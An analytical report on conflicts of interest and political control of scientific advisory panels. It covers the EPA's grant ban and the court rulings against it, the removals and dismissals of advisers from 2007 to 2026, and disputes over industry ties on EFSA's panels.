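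But the comparison with company money is weaker than it looks. A drug company may cancel a trial at a professor's university if the panel votes against the drug, whereas an EPA grant to study asthma normally continues whether the clean air panel recommends 60 parts per billion or 75. The EPA awards its research grants competitively, outside experts help review the applications, and the advisory panels have no say in who wins. The agency's peer review handbook said there "generally should be no question" about such a grantee's ability to advise it independently on other projects. Shortly before the ban, the EPA had defended its grantees in court against a claim that they lacked independence.

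A grantee does have a conflict when the panel reviews her own research, but the EPA already handled that by recusal. Two members of the Science Advisory Board with grants to study the Great Lakes sat out its review of a report on restoring the lakes, and stayed on for everything else. Members of the clean air panel's review groups also recused themselves in 2016 and 2017 from discussions of studies they had co-written. In 2013 the EPA's inspector general found the procedures adequate but thought that staff did not always clearly follow them, and asked for better records. That finding hardly justifies removing every grantee.

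The panels challenged the EPA in at least two cases, which is evidence against the idea that grants made advisers timid. The clean air panel wanted a much lower ozone limit than the agency chose. In the summary of a 2015 draft report on fracking, the EPA claimed there was no evidence of "widespread, systemic impacts" on drinking water, although the report itself described several cases of contamination. The Science Advisory Board objected to this inconsistency, and the EPA revised the report. More than three-quarters of the Board's members were academics at around that time.

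Two cases are too few to rule out that advisers were timid elsewhere. They also fit the theory that the panels leaned toward regulation, since both times the advisers were more worried about pollution than the agency was. But that bias would come from which scientists the EPA chose, and banning grants is a poor way to correct it. A scientist who thinks air pollution is a serious danger may study it with an EPA grant, and she will still think so after she gives up the grant. Sheppard kept her seat and presumably did not change her views, so the ban's main effect in her case was that she lost her part in a $3 million study.

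The ban also excluded people the EPA had good reason to want. Higher education associations warned Pruitt in a letter, *EPA Advisory Boards and Committees* (2017), that he would remove "the nation's most proficient scientific experts". Universities have an interest in defending their own staff, but some evidence supports the claim. The Emmett Environmental Law & Policy Clinic at Harvard, which filed briefs for former federal officials opposed to the ban, cites a National Academy of Sciences review of one category of EPA grants. Half of the grants reviewed had led to at least one of the most highly cited publications in their field. The clinic adds that the EPA funds research on new environmental questions, so grantees may be most of the experts on a narrow subject.

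The exceptions are the hardest part of the ban to defend. If Pruitt's aim was to protect advice from financial pressure, he left out the people who were probably under the most pressure. A state agency that depends on EPA grants has as much reason to please the EPA as a university does, and a company has a direct stake in how strictly the EPA regulates it.

A narrower rule would have been reasonable. Some EPA panels review the agency's research plans, and a grantee who advises the EPA to spend more on her own subject clearly stands to gain. The agency could have made grantees step aside from advice about its research spending, or kept them off panels that mainly give such advice. Either rule would have addressed the best argument for the ban while still letting air pollution experts advise on air pollution limits.

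### Three lawsuits

Scientists and advocacy groups challenged the ban in courts in Washington, D.C., Massachusetts and New York. They relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency must show that it considered the important facts and had a sensible reason for its action. The Act exempts decisions that the law leaves entirely to the agency, where a judge would have no standard to apply. The EPA argued that its choice of advisers was such a decision.

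The agency won the first round in early 2019, on different grounds in each court:

- On February 12, the federal district court in Washington ruled that judges could not review the ban, and that it would be lawful even if they could.
- On March 21, a New York judge dismissed a suit by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, for lack of standing, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Wheeler* (2019). Standing is the right to sue, which depends on having suffered a concrete harm.
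- On March 27, a Massachusetts judge dismissed a suit by Sheppard and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a research and advocacy group. Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (2019) reports that he found no objective standard for deciding when a panel is fairly balanced.

The NRDC sued again in June 2019, this time relying on harm to its members, who included Adams. It won on February 10, 2020, when Judge Denise Cote held in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* that the Federal Advisory Committee Act did give judges a standard to apply, and that the ban was arbitrary.

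Cote objected mainly that the EPA had reversed a long-standing policy without saying why ethics reviews and recusals were no longer enough. The agency had not cited one example of a grantee giving biased advice. It pointed to letters from members of Congress and regional groups, but those mostly asked for new members and wider regional representation, and none suggested that a grant might be a conflict. There was also no evidence that the EPA had checked how many of its advisers held grants, which it needed to know to keep the panels balanced. And it had ignored the scientists who had planned their research around multi-year appointments and then had to choose between their grants and their appointments.

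Cote rejected two of the NRDC's other arguments. The NRDC argued that the EPA should have asked for public comments first, but she thought this unnecessary for a general statement of policy. It also argued that the agency needed approval from the Office of Government Ethics, and she ruled that the NRDC had no right to sue over that requirement.

In the Massachusetts case, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, Judge Kayatta (2020) wrote for the First Circuit appeals court on March 23 that judges could review the ban under the Act's requirements of fair balance and freedom from inappropriate influence. He imagined an agency announcing that only people paid by a regulated business could serve on a panel. If courts could not review even that, he argued, the Act would have failed to stop one of the abuses that led Congress to pass it. This strong argument partly settled the old disagreement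 over whether courts can enforce the balance requirement. The First Circuit sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the ban broke the law.

In New York, the EPA asked Cote to leave the ban in place while it looked for a better justification. She refused on April 15 and vacated the ban, so it no longer had any legal force (*NRDC v. EPA*, Cote 2020). National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA's Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out* quotes her calling the EPA's failings "serious".

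A unanimous three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled six days later. Unlike the First Circuit, it took its standard from government regulations that require agency heads to check advisers' interests against federal ethics rules. It then considered three arguments against the ban.

The court rejected the scientists' first argument, that the EPA could not set stricter ethics rules than the Office of Government Ethics. It pointed out that the office's regulations allow agencies to add to them.

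They won the second argument, that the EPA had not adequately explained the ban. Quoting an older case, the court said the directive had crossed the line from "the tolerably terse" to "the intolerably mute". Pruitt had written that grants could compromise an adviser, but did not mention that both the EPA and the ethics office had concluded the opposite. He also had not considered whether the ban would exclude the experts the agency needed, although several laws require it to use the best available science.

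The scientists also won their third argument, which was about procedure. An agency that wants to issue its own binding ethics rule must send it to the ethics office for approval and publish it jointly with that office, and the EPA had done neither. Cote had rejected a similar claim because the ethics regulations do not give anyone a right to sue. The D.C. Circuit held that this did not prevent a challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act.

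### Whether a better ban would be lawful

None of these courts ruled that a research grant can never be a reason to exclude an adviser. The D.C. Circuit wrote that "nothing prevents EPA" from excluding people it used to allow, as long as it explains why. To bring back the ban, the agency would have to acknowledge its old policy, give reasons for dropping it, consider the loss of expertise and get the ethics office to agree.

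A new ban might fail in court even with a better explanation, because the courts did not decide whether the ban itself made the panels unfairly balanced. That would be the hardest issue for any new version. A ban that removes mostly university scientists and leaves company scientists in place shifts the balance toward industry, and the EPA would need evidence that grants are the greater threat to good advice, which it did not have in 2020. A rule that also covered industry money would be easier to defend in court, but it might leave few experts to choose from. Only five of the painkiller panel's 32 members had no link to a drug company.

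On June 24, 2020, the EPA announced that it would not appeal Cote's decision and would return to the policies it had before the directive (EPA 2020). It insisted that it could still regulate advisers who held grants. But it had imposed its blanket ban without issuing an ethics regulation, and it accepted that any such ban should take that form and have the ethics office's agreement.

No one got their seat back when the EPA retreated. The NRDC had agreed that striking down the ban would not require the EPA to reopen any panel's membership, so the people the agency had appointed in the meantime stayed. Both main panels kept their altered membership until a new administration carried out mass dismissals in 2021.

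### Who filled the seats

Under the EPA's written procedure for choosing advisers, staff collect nominations and draw up a short list with a first choice and an alternate for each point of view the panel needs, and they explain their choices. Ethics officials check the candidates' financial forms, lawyers review the list, and the Administrator or the deputy makes the final choice. The short list leaves a record of whom the staff thought best qualified.

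GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) found that the agency had skipped this step for 20 people it appointed to the Science Advisory Board and the clean air panel in fiscal year 2018, which began in the same month as the directive. Staff instead briefed the agency's leaders, who chose from all the nominees. The EPA replied that the briefings were more rigorous than a list. The appointment files GAO requested did not include the briefing documents, so outsiders could not tell whether the leaders had followed the staff's advice.

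The EPA also did its ordinary ethics checks poorly. GAO examined the financial disclosure forms of 74 advisers appointed or reappointed between October 2016 and March 2018. On 17 of the forms, no ethics official had certified that the adviser complied with the rules. For 42, GAO could not tell whether anyone had reviewed the form on time. The EPA admitted that its ethics office had been short of staff, at times in 2017 with the equivalent of fewer than three full-time positions. The forms cover company ties as well as grants, so the EPA could have started to address concerns about its advisers' independence by reviewing them properly.

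The membership of two panels changed sharply in the 14 months after January 2017, by GAO's count.

| | January 2017 | March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Science Advisory Board: academics | 36 of 47 (77%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Science Advisory Board: all others | 11 | 22 |
| Board of Scientific Counselors: academics | 11 of 17 (65%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Board of Scientific Counselors: government | 3 | 6 |
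| Board of Scientific Counselors: industry | 1 | 3 |

A new president does not normally bring such a change. In the same period after January 2009, the academic share of the Science Advisory Board went from 83% to 82%. The EPA disputed some of the figures for the Board of Scientific Counselors, but its own count also showed a fall in academics, from 13 of 19 members to three of 15. The agency counted four industry members in 2018.

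The Emmett Clinic cites an analysis of the Science Advisory Board's membership by the Union of Concerned Scientists. Between 2017 and 2019, industry scientists rose from 6% of the Board to 22%, and consultants, most of them linked to industry, rose from 2% to 18%. University scientists fell from 79% to 47%. The Union of Concerned Scientists was suing the EPA at the time, but its figures for university scientists are close to GAO's, which is some reason to trust its other figures.

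The EPA told GAO that it had deliberately cut the number of academics on the Science Advisory Board to restore balance, because they had become too large a share for "one stakeholder group". "Stakeholder group" is a strange term for university scientists. A toxicologist and an economist at different universities may disagree about almost everything, and they have no common product to protect. The Federal Advisory Committee Act calls for a balance of points of view, and a person's employer is only a rough guide to their point of view.

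The new membership was not obviously better balanced by region either, although regional balance was another of Pruitt's four principles. The South's share of the Science Advisory Board rose from 28% to 52%, while the Northeast's fell from 28% to 14%. The EPA objected that GAO should have used the agency's own ten regions instead of the Census Bureau's four.

Nobody has shown how much of the change was due to the ban. On the day he announced it, Pruitt also said he would appoint new leaders and members to the three panels whose members had received the $77 million in grants. Advisers serve at the Administrator's pleasure, so Pruitt could have replaced many of the academics without the ban by not reappointing them when their terms ended. The ban let him remove some of them sooner and present the removals as a matter of ethics.

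## Removal and replacement of EPA advisers, 2007 to 2026

Ten years before Pruitt's ban, the EPA removed Deborah Rice, a toxicologist for the state of Maine, from an advisory panel over her public statements about a flame retardant. She had chaired the panel of five outside experts on flame retardants. The chemical industry's trade association complained that she had spoken in favor of banning one of them, and the EPA deleted her comments from the panel's report. Since then, two administrations have each dismissed every member of the agency's two main panels, in 2021 and 2025.

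### Deborah Rice and the flame retardants

Rice's panel reviewed the EPA's draft safe doses for four chemicals called PBDEs, including decaBDE, which was still common in televisions and other electronics. The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education, which ran the review for the EPA, chose the five members from candidates the agency had approved. The panel was not chartered under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so the Act's balance requirement did not apply.

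The official account is the EPA Office of Inspector General's *No Violations Found Regarding Removal of Comments from an External Peer Review* (2009). In October 2006 Rice checked "No" on a disclosure form when asked whether she had made public statements or taken positions on the chemicals, but noted that she had written a review of their health effects for Maine's legislature. On February 15, 2007, a week before the panel met, she testified in Maine for a ban on decaBDE. The next day the institute emailed the panel members to ask about any changes, "particularly financial changes", and she replied that there were none.

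The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, wrote to the EPA in May, after the panel had finished and its comments were online. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the council called Rice "a fervent advocate of banning deca-BDE" in the letter. It asked the agency to base its assessment on data and opinions from people other than Rice. In August the EPA replaced the report with a version that left out Rice's comments and didn't mention the change. In November, after a second letter from the council, the EPA added a notice attributing the change to "the perception of a potential conflict of interest".

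The council had accused Rice of bias, not of standing to gain financially. The EPA called this a "conflict of interest", which made a stated view sound like a financial stake. Two senior officials later told the EPA Office of Inspector General that the real problem was her failure to disclose the testimony. The explanations may have kept changing because nobody had written down the reasons at the time.

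Rice had a good answer to the charge of bias. In *Testimony of Deborah Rice, Ph.D* (2008), she told a House committee that giving legislators her scientific opinion was part of her job. If an informed opinion counted as bias, she argued, only people who knew nothing about a chemical could review it. She also pointed out that Maine was asking whether safer substitutes existed, while the EPA panel was reviewing how much of each chemical a person could safely swallow. Even so, someone who has just called for a ban may well lean toward a lower safe dose.

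Rice's answer on disclosure was weaker. Chemistry World's *Rice clashes with industry over PBDE safety at Congressional hearing* reports that she had not connected the testimony with her EPA work. But the form asked about positions on the chemicals, and she had testified only the day before the reminder. At the same hearing Sharon Kneiss, a vice president of the council, blamed the EPA for vetting the panel badly. Kneiss said the council had asked the agency to disregard Rice's views because by then there was no satisfactory way to repair the damage.

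The EPA could have published the comments with a note about the testimony, so that readers could judge them. Its handbook advised against choosing reviewers who had clearly taken sides, but allowed a reviewer to address an appearance of bias by disclosing past involvement at the start of a meeting. Deleting finished comments set a bad precedent, because it gives a company that dislikes a review a reason to search the reviewers' pasts for grounds to have it erased.

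It is unclear how much the deletion changed. EPA staff found no sign that Rice had influenced the other members, and thought her comments made no difference because the others had said much the same. The Environmental Working Group, an advocacy group, disagreed. Its *EPA Axes Panel Chair at Request of Chemical Industry Lobbyists* (2008) compared the two versions line by line and found that only Rice had said the risks of the four chemicals should be added together.

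She had also objected to one of the safety factors by which the EPA divides the dose that seems harmless in animals to get a safe dose for people. The EPA had used a factor of 3 because the animals had received only a single day's dose, and the group argued for 10. That change alone would have cut the safe dose by 70%.

### Industry reviewers on other panels

Rice's case caused an uproar mainly because the EPA seemed to treat industry scientists more leniently. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's press release *Dingell, Stupak Probe EPA Conflict of Interest Rules* (2008) contrasted her removal with at least nine EPA panels that had included people with alleged financial interests in the chemical industry. The allegation comes from a request for documents, and the press release also refers to nine individuals, so the number of panels is uncertain.

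The Environmental Working Group examined seven panels from 2007 and objected to 17 reviewers. One worked for ExxonMobil and sat on the panel for ethylene oxide, which the company made. Another, on the acrylamide panel, had told the media that acrylamide in food was not a breast cancer risk, no matter how much people ate. Her case is the closest to Rice's, because both had taken a public position on the chemical under review. Most of the other 15 are weaker examples, because the group counted 13 people whose *employers* had done work for chemical makers or received money from them.

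The EPA Office of Inspector General concluded that the agency had broken no law or rule in Rice's case. That standard was fairly easy to meet, since the handbook was only guidance and did not cover complaints made after a panel had met. In a second report, *EPA Can Improve Its Process for Establishing Peer Review Panels* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2009), the office found that the EPA center responsible for the review had only a vague definition of "impartial". It recommended a clearer definition, written records of decisions about conflicts and a procedure for late complaints, and the EPA agreed.

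Late in 2009 the agency and several manufacturers agreed to phase out decaBDE. The agreement supports Rice's view of the chemical, but it doesn't settle whether she should have disclosed her testimony.

### The dismissals of March 2021

On March 31, 2021, Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA Administrator, dismissed all 49 members of the Science Advisory Board and the clean air panel. EPA (2021) gave three reasons: the grant ban had kept qualified scientists out, the previous administration had abolished expert groups that helped the clean air panel, and that administration had skipped the normal steps for appointing members. Regan invited the dismissed members to reapply.

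Regan gave specific reasons that outsiders could check, and GAO and the courts had already confirmed much of what he said about the ban and the appointments. It is less clear that these reasons justified dismissing everyone, since he could have reopened only the 20 seats that the EPA had filled without a short list. His best argument for going further was that the ban had shrunk the pool of candidates for every appointment made while it was in force, including those that otherwise followed the rules.

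Two Republicans on the House Oversight Committee called the dismissals an apparent "political purge" in their *Letter to Michael Regan on Science Advisory Boards* (2021). They recalled that Democrats had protested in 2017 when the EPA declined to renew nine members of another panel. Regan, by contrast, had dismissed people before their terms ended.

Some of the scientists agreed. Michael Honeycutt, who chaired the Science Advisory Board until 2020, thought both Pruitt's grant ban and Regan's dismissals were wrong, according to *Regan's contentious bid to reset EPA scientific integrity* (Bogardus, 2021). Robert Mace, a dismissed member who served under both Obama and Trump, worried that the dismissals sent the message that "each administration gets its own science". Regan replied that he had consulted career staff and that the decision was "not politically motivated at all".

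Of the two panels he dismissed, the Science Advisory Board had criticized several of the Trump administration's plans to loosen regulations (Reilly, 2021, *Decks cleared*), so choosing the members had not guaranteed their loyalty. The clean air panel, chaired by Tony Cox, a consultant who had worked for the American Petroleum Institute, had been more helpful to the administration. It had recommended leaving the limits on soot unchanged, contrary to the conclusions of EPA staff.

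Regan named a new clean air panel within three months. Its chair, Elizabeth Anne Sheppard, had given up her part in an EPA grant under Pruitt's ban. The new panel voted for stricter soot limits, and the EPA tightened them in 2024. The change of members is probably the main reason for the reversal, though newer studies may explain part of it.

### Young v. EPA

Cox and Stanley Young, a former member of the Science Advisory Board, applied unsuccessfully for seats on the new panels. Young sued in October 2021, and Cox joined him. In *Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Mandamus Relief* (Young, 2021), Young accused the EPA of replacing industry representatives with academics "financially beholden to EPA" for their grants. Pruitt had made much the same argument for his ban.

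In *Memorandum Opinion* (2022), Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected their claims about the clean air panel. He held that courts could enforce the balance requirement, but that a technical panel could meet it with a range of expertise and did not need anyone from industry. The seven members covered fields such as toxicology, respiratory medicine, ecology and biostatistics. Kelly accepted that Regan might have chosen only people who wanted stricter limits, but ruled that the panel was still lawful.

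On that reading, the balance requirement does almost nothing to stop an official from choosing advisers for their views, because any Administrator can find a toxicologist, a lung doctor, an ecologist and a statistician who agree about soot.

Kelly also found the protections against inappropriate influence sufficient. He asked whether ethics rules and disclosure forms were in place, and did not think the law required him to examine each member's independence.

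Cox and Young appealed their claims about the panel's balance and the EPA's explanation for its choices. They lost again in July 2024, this time because they had no standing to sue, as Judge Walker (2024) wrote for the D.C. Circuit in *S. Stanley Young, Dr. v. EPA*. He reasoned that nobody has a right to a seat and that they had no evidence that the selection had been slanted against them. With about 100 candidates for seven seats, some views were bound to go unrepresented. Even if a panel's makeup could be enough to show an injury, Walker thought, an excluded person would need a direct interest in the panel's work, such as the owner of a regulated company would have. The court threw out Kelly's ruling on those two claims and ordered him to dismiss them. Kelly had put the claims about the Science Advisory Board on hold during the appeal.

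After this decision, an Administrator who dismisses every adviser and picks new ones is much harder to challenge in court than one who issues a written policy, even though mass dismissal removes far more advisers. Scientists defeated Pruitt's ban because it was a written policy whose reasons and effects judges could examine. The 2026 order that blocked most of Kennedy's vaccine appointees suggests that judges elsewhere may still require balanced panels, but the government has appealed it.

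### The dismissals of January 2025

The second Trump administration dismissed both panels on January 28, 2025, eight days after the inauguration and before the Senate had confirmed the new Administrator, Lee Zeldin. Some members had two to three years left in their terms. The acting Administrator, James Payne, told them that the EPA needed advice "consistent with its legal obligations to advance our core mission". A spokesperson added that the agency wanted to reverse "the politicization" of the panels under Biden, according to Inside Climate News' *Reset or Purge?*

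That charge had some basis, since Regan had dismissed every member and then chosen a clean air panel with nobody from industry. But the administration did not point to any specific fault in his selections. For *‘Do what y’all need to do’*, Reilly (2025) obtained about 100 pages of the EPA's internal emails and found no discussion of why the administration dismissed the members. The agency had blacked out what seem to be drafts of the dismissal notice, which may contain some of the reasoning. The career official who ran the panels' staff office learned of the decision late that same day, when he had to send out the notices.

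Jeremy Sarnat, who had chaired the clean air panel since October, objected that the EPA had appointed him as a scientist who studies air pollution and health, not as a political appointee. Christopher Frey, who had led the EPA's research office under Biden, called the dismissals "a flat-out purge" and said they differed from Regan's. Frey was not neutral, since he had served in the administration that carried out the earlier dismissals, but Regan had at least given reasons that others could check.

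The clean air panel then had no members for more than 13 months, and the Science Advisory Board had none for more than 14. Reviews of the limits on lead, ozone and nitrogen oxides were already under way.

### The panels of 2026

In March 2026, Zeldin named a seven-member clean air panel, with Cox as chair and Young as a member. Both men had earlier tried and failed to win seats in court. In April, he named a 37-member Science Advisory Board, which also includes Cox.

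The counts below use the employers listed in two 2026 EPA announcements, *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* and *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Science Advisory Board*. One member of the Board works for both a university and an engineering firm and counts here as an academic.

| Employer | Science Advisory Board | Clean air panel |
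|---|---|---|
| Universities | 21 | 0 |
| Chemical, oil, steel and materials companies | 5 | 2 |
| Consultants and other small or professional firms | 6 | 2 |
| State agencies | 3 | 2 |
| Water and sewer utilities | 2 | 0 |
| Medical practice | 0 | 1 |

Academics hold 57% of the seats on the Science Advisory Board, down from 77% in January 2017 but up from 50% in March 2018. The clean air panel has changed much more. Academics usually make up most of it, but Zeldin chose none, although many had been nominated (Reilly and Guillén, 2026, *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*). He said the panel's two members from state air pollution agencies gave the states a stronger voice.

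Zeldin promised that the Board would give "rigorous, independent, evidence-based, scientific advice". Critics have objected to some of the appointments. Guillén (2026) noted in *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board* that the members include a prominent critic of mainstream climate science and two employees of Chemours. Chemours makes products with PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Adds More Pesticide Industry Reps to Science Board*. The other three company employees on the Board work for Dow, Corteva and ExxonMobil.

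The Board has advised the EPA on PFAS in drinking water before, so the Chemours employees, Shawn Gannon and Sean Uhl, could face a direct conflict. Gannon also sits on the Board's committee for chemical assessments. The ethics exemption for matters that affect a whole industry alike would probably cover a general discussion of research methods. It would be much harder to apply to a limit on a chemical that only a few companies make, and it would not cover any Chemours shares the two men own. Recusal would deal with these conflicts fairly well, as it did for the academics who had studied the Great Lakes. The EPA did not mention any recusals or ethics reviews in its two announcements.

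### Why screening did not protect the panels

Conflict-of-interest rules apply to each candidate separately, so they do not stop an Administrator from choosing a panel whose members all share the same opinion. In 2021 Regan had about 100 candidates for the seven clean air seats. If ethics officials had disqualified half of them, about 50 would have remained, enough for an Administrator to find seven who agreed.

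Cox chaired the clean air panel under Trump, lost his seat under Biden and became chair again in 2026. The criminal conflict-of-interest law was essentially the same throughout, and nobody removed him for breaking it, so whether he served depended only on who ran the EPA.

This may eventually hurt the EPA as well, since the clean air panel's support helps the agency's pollution limits survive in court. Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), a law firm's blog post, suggests that repeated overhauls could make courts doubt the panels' objectivity and defer to them less.

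### Fixed terms, removal for cause and outside nomination

EPA advisers already had three-year terms, but the Administrator could dismiss them at any time. A stronger rule would stagger the terms and allow removal only for cause, meaning for reasons listed in advance, such as hiding a financial interest or failing to do the work. Congress would probably have to put this into law, since the next Administrator could repeal an EPA policy.

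The length of members' terms strongly affects how quickly a new Administrator can replace a board. On a board of 42 with staggered three-year terms, 14 seats would open each year, and a new Administrator would have chosen two-thirds of the members after two years. With six-year terms, seven seats would open each year, and it would take more than three years to appoint a majority. On the clean air panel, by contrast, all seven members have two-year terms that end in 2028, so the present administration can fill every seat again before the next president takes office.

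Panels also need a rule for what happens when members' terms end. The terms of members of the EPA's Children's Health Protection Advisory Committee ended in February 2026, and the agency had appointed no successors by late September, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Former CHPAC members urge EPA to restore Children’s Health Protection Advisory Committee* (2026). An official can thus stop a panel from giving advice without dismissing anyone, by leaving its seats empty. Letting members stay until their successors are appointed would remove most of the incentive to do this.

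A serious drawback of allowing removal only for cause is that it also protects badly chosen members. If that rule had existed in 2021, Regan would have had to keep people who won their seats while an unlawful ban shut out their competitors. A sensible law would let an Administrator reopen a seat if a court or an inspector general found that the agency had broken the rules in filling it. In a case like Rice's, the law should also require the agency to give written reasons and let the member reply before it acts.

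An official can weaken a panel without removing anyone, so members need control over their agenda as well as secure seats. After the Science Advisory Board criticized the first Trump administration's plans, Administrator Andrew Wheeler stopped letting ordinary members help choose which proposed rules to examine. The Biden administration reversed this change.

Outside nomination would limit the initial choice of members, but the EPA's current open process does little to restrain the Administrator, who can choose whichever nominees he likes. Anyone can nominate a candidate, and there were 165 candidates for the 2026 Board. Their backers included a chemical company lobbyist and a group that plays down the dangers of climate change, according to E&E News' *Chemical giant, climate skeptics vie for seats on EPA science panel*.

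Requiring the EPA administrator to fill each vacancy from three names proposed by a body such as the National Academy of Sciences would restrain him more. But the nominating body would have its own leanings, and one run mainly by academics might overlook good scientists in industry and state agencies. Requiring each list to include several points of view would help, though someone would still have to decide what counts as a point of view.

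### Should elected governments choose their advisers?

The main objection to all of these rules is that they are undemocratic. Voters elect a president to change policy, and a new Administrator may not want to depend on scientists whom the other party chose. Courts give weight to the clean air panel's advice, so the panel has power even though its members are not elected.

This is a good argument for letting governments choose who advises them on policy, but it is much weaker for scientific questions. An election can settle how much a country is willing to pay for cleaner air, but not how many people a given amount of soot kills. Under staggered terms, the Administrator would still make the final decision and could reject the panel's advice, as long as he gave his reasons.

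The EPA already has separate panels for scientific and policy advice. Its Clean Air Act Advisory Committee advises on policy as well as technical issues, and the government told Kelly's court that 17 of the committee's 40 members had ties to industry. An Administrator could freely choose the members of that committee while the scientists on the other panel served out their terms.

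## Industry ties on EFSA panels, 2010 to 2017

In 2013 campaigners reviewed the declarations of interests of all 209 scientists on EFSA's panels and concluded that 122 had at least one conflict of interest (Corporate Europe Observatory, *Unhappy meal. The European Food Safety Authority's independence problem*). EFSA had read the same declarations and let all 209 serve. The main dispute at EFSA was over which industry ties should disqualify advisers, whereas at the EPA it was over who chose them.

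### What the panels do

EFSA had ten scientific panels in this period, each covering a field such as food additives, pesticides, nutrition or genetically modified organisms (GMOs). A separate Scientific Committee worked on methods that all the panels shared. Each panel had up to 21 members, who served three-year terms. Small working groups drafted each opinion, and the full panel then reviewed and adopted it. Around 1,200 outside experts took part in EFSA's work, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012).

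About two-thirds of EFSA's workload concerns products that companies sell or want to sell. The companies supply the safety studies, and panel members judge them without running experiments themselves. The European Commission and national governments then decide what to allow. They can reject EFSA's advice, but EU courts give great weight to scientific opinions like EFSA's, as the Alpharma ruling shows. A company probably has little chance of selling an additive in the EU if EFSA's opinion is unfavourable.

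### Diána Bánáti and the Life Sciences Institute

Diána Bánáti, a Hungarian scientist, became chair of EFSA's management board in 2008. The board appoints the panel members and adopts the agency's independence policy, but it does not write scientific opinions. In September 2010 José Bové, a French Green member of the European Parliament, pointed out that Bánáti sat on the board of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a non-profit funded largely by food, chemical and drug companies. Greens/EFA's *EFSA and GMOs* (2010), a press release from Bové's parliamentary group, lists Monsanto, Syngenta and Kraft among the companies ILSI represented. Bové called on Bánáti to resign and wanted the EU to annul every GMO authorization from her time as chair.

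EFSA's board asked Bánáti only to leave management positions in organizations that represented the food industry. She gave up several posts but kept the one at ILSI. Marion Nestle, a nutrition expert at New York University, concluded that the board must have considered ILSI a public health organization. The board re-elected Bánáti as chair, according to The Ecologist's *EU food safety chief forced to quit GM lobby role*, and within days she also left the ILSI board.

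EFSA (2012) announced that she had resigned on May 8, 2012, at the agency's request, because she was taking a job at ILSI. The Green group claimed much of the credit in *EU agencies* (Greens/EFA 2012), a day before Parliament was due to vote on EFSA's accounts.

According to FoodNavigator's *Can EFSA ever cut ties with industry?*, there was no evidence that ILSI had influenced anything Bánáti did at EFSA. The agency's then director, Catherine Geslain-Lanéelle, admitted only to a "perception issue". Bové's demand to annul the GMO authorizations went much too far, because the GMO panel, not the board, had assessed those products.

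The case did show, though, that EFSA had been more lenient with the experts who wrote its opinions than with the members of its board. The European Court of Auditors found that, after media criticism, two board members had given up posts at a worldwide non-profit funded mainly by the food industry, while six of EFSA's scientific experts still had links to it. The auditors did not name the organization, but EFSA's reply made clear that it was ILSI. After Bánáti's resignation, EFSA asked its experts to leave their ILSI positions too.

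### The auditors' report and the delayed accounts

In 2011, the European Parliament asked the European Court of Auditors to examine how EU agencies handled conflicts of interest. The auditors chose the agencies for food, medicines, chemicals and aviation safety, and concluded that none of the four managed conflicts adequately. EFSA and the medicines agency had the most advanced rules, while the aviation agency had no policy of its own.

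The auditors found several gaps at EFSA:

- The agency screened candidates before appointing them, but without clearly specified criteria.
- When an expert's new declaration clearly contradicted an earlier one, EFSA did not always ask why.
- Experts had to declare the interests of family members in their household, but EFSA had not said which of these were acceptable.
- The published minutes did not always show which agenda item a declared interest affected.
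- EFSA put no restrictions on the jobs that experts took after they left.

In one of the auditors' examples, most members of an EFSA scientific body had promoted a concept in publications and workshops before reviewing it for the agency. EFSA saw no conflict. It replied that such concepts usually came from international standards and that experts were inevitably deeply involved in their subjects. It also argued that its panels brought together different schools of thought, but that argument is weak if most of the group had already taken the same side.

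EFSA should have been more careful, because its own policy documents recognized that a scientist's earlier research on a subject could create a conflict of interest (EFSA 2007). They even gave the example of a vegetarian assessing meat products. But EFSA left the decision about each expert to the head of the unit that supported the panel, in consultation with the panel's chair.

The auditors did not judge any individual case. They finished their fieldwork in October 2011, and that December EFSA adopted a new policy barring industry employees from its panels, so it could fairly say that some of the criticism was out of date. EFSA also reported checking more than 8,000 declarations in 2011 and excluding experts from all or part of its activities on 356 occasions.

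In May 2012, before the auditors had reported, Parliament delayed its approval of EFSA's 2010 accounts by six months, partly because of how the agency handled conflicts of interest. It also delayed approval of the medicines agency's accounts. The approval vote, known as the budget discharge, became Parliament's main way of putting pressure on EFSA, and Parliament used later votes to demand specific changes to the rules.

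### The count of 2013

Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates corporate lobbying in the EU, tested the new policy using only the interests that scientists had declared to EFSA. It classed 460 of the 849 interests it examined as conflicts. Of the scientists, 122 had at least one conflict, which the group reported as 58% of the total and later as 59%.

On every panel but one, most of the scientists had conflicts of interest. The nutrition panel had the most conflicts, with 113 among 17 of its 20 members, about a quarter of all those the group found. One member of the animal feed panel had 24.

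The total was high mainly because Corporate Europe Observatory counted ties that fell anywhere within EFSA's remit, which covers the whole food chain, while EFSA considered only ties within the field of the scientist's own panel. Under the group's test, but not EFSA's, a grant from a food company to study human nutrition disqualifies a member of the animal welfare panel.

According to the group, the new policy had kept 85 experts off EFSA's panels, yet the eight panels EFSA had renewed under it had about the same share of members with conflicts as the two it had not yet renewed. This was partly because EFSA was turning away people with ties in a panel's own field, while the group was also counting ties elsewhere in the industry.

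Besides disputing definitions, the group argued that EFSA had broken its own rules and that a proper check would have excluded seven panel chairs and three vice-chairs. EFSA insisted that it had applied the rules correctly.

### The count of 2017

In June 2017, shortly before EFSA's board voted on another new policy, Corporate Europe Observatory published a second count in *Recruitment Errors* (2017). It found that 46% of 211 experts had a conflict of interest, based on declarations the group had downloaded in December 2015.

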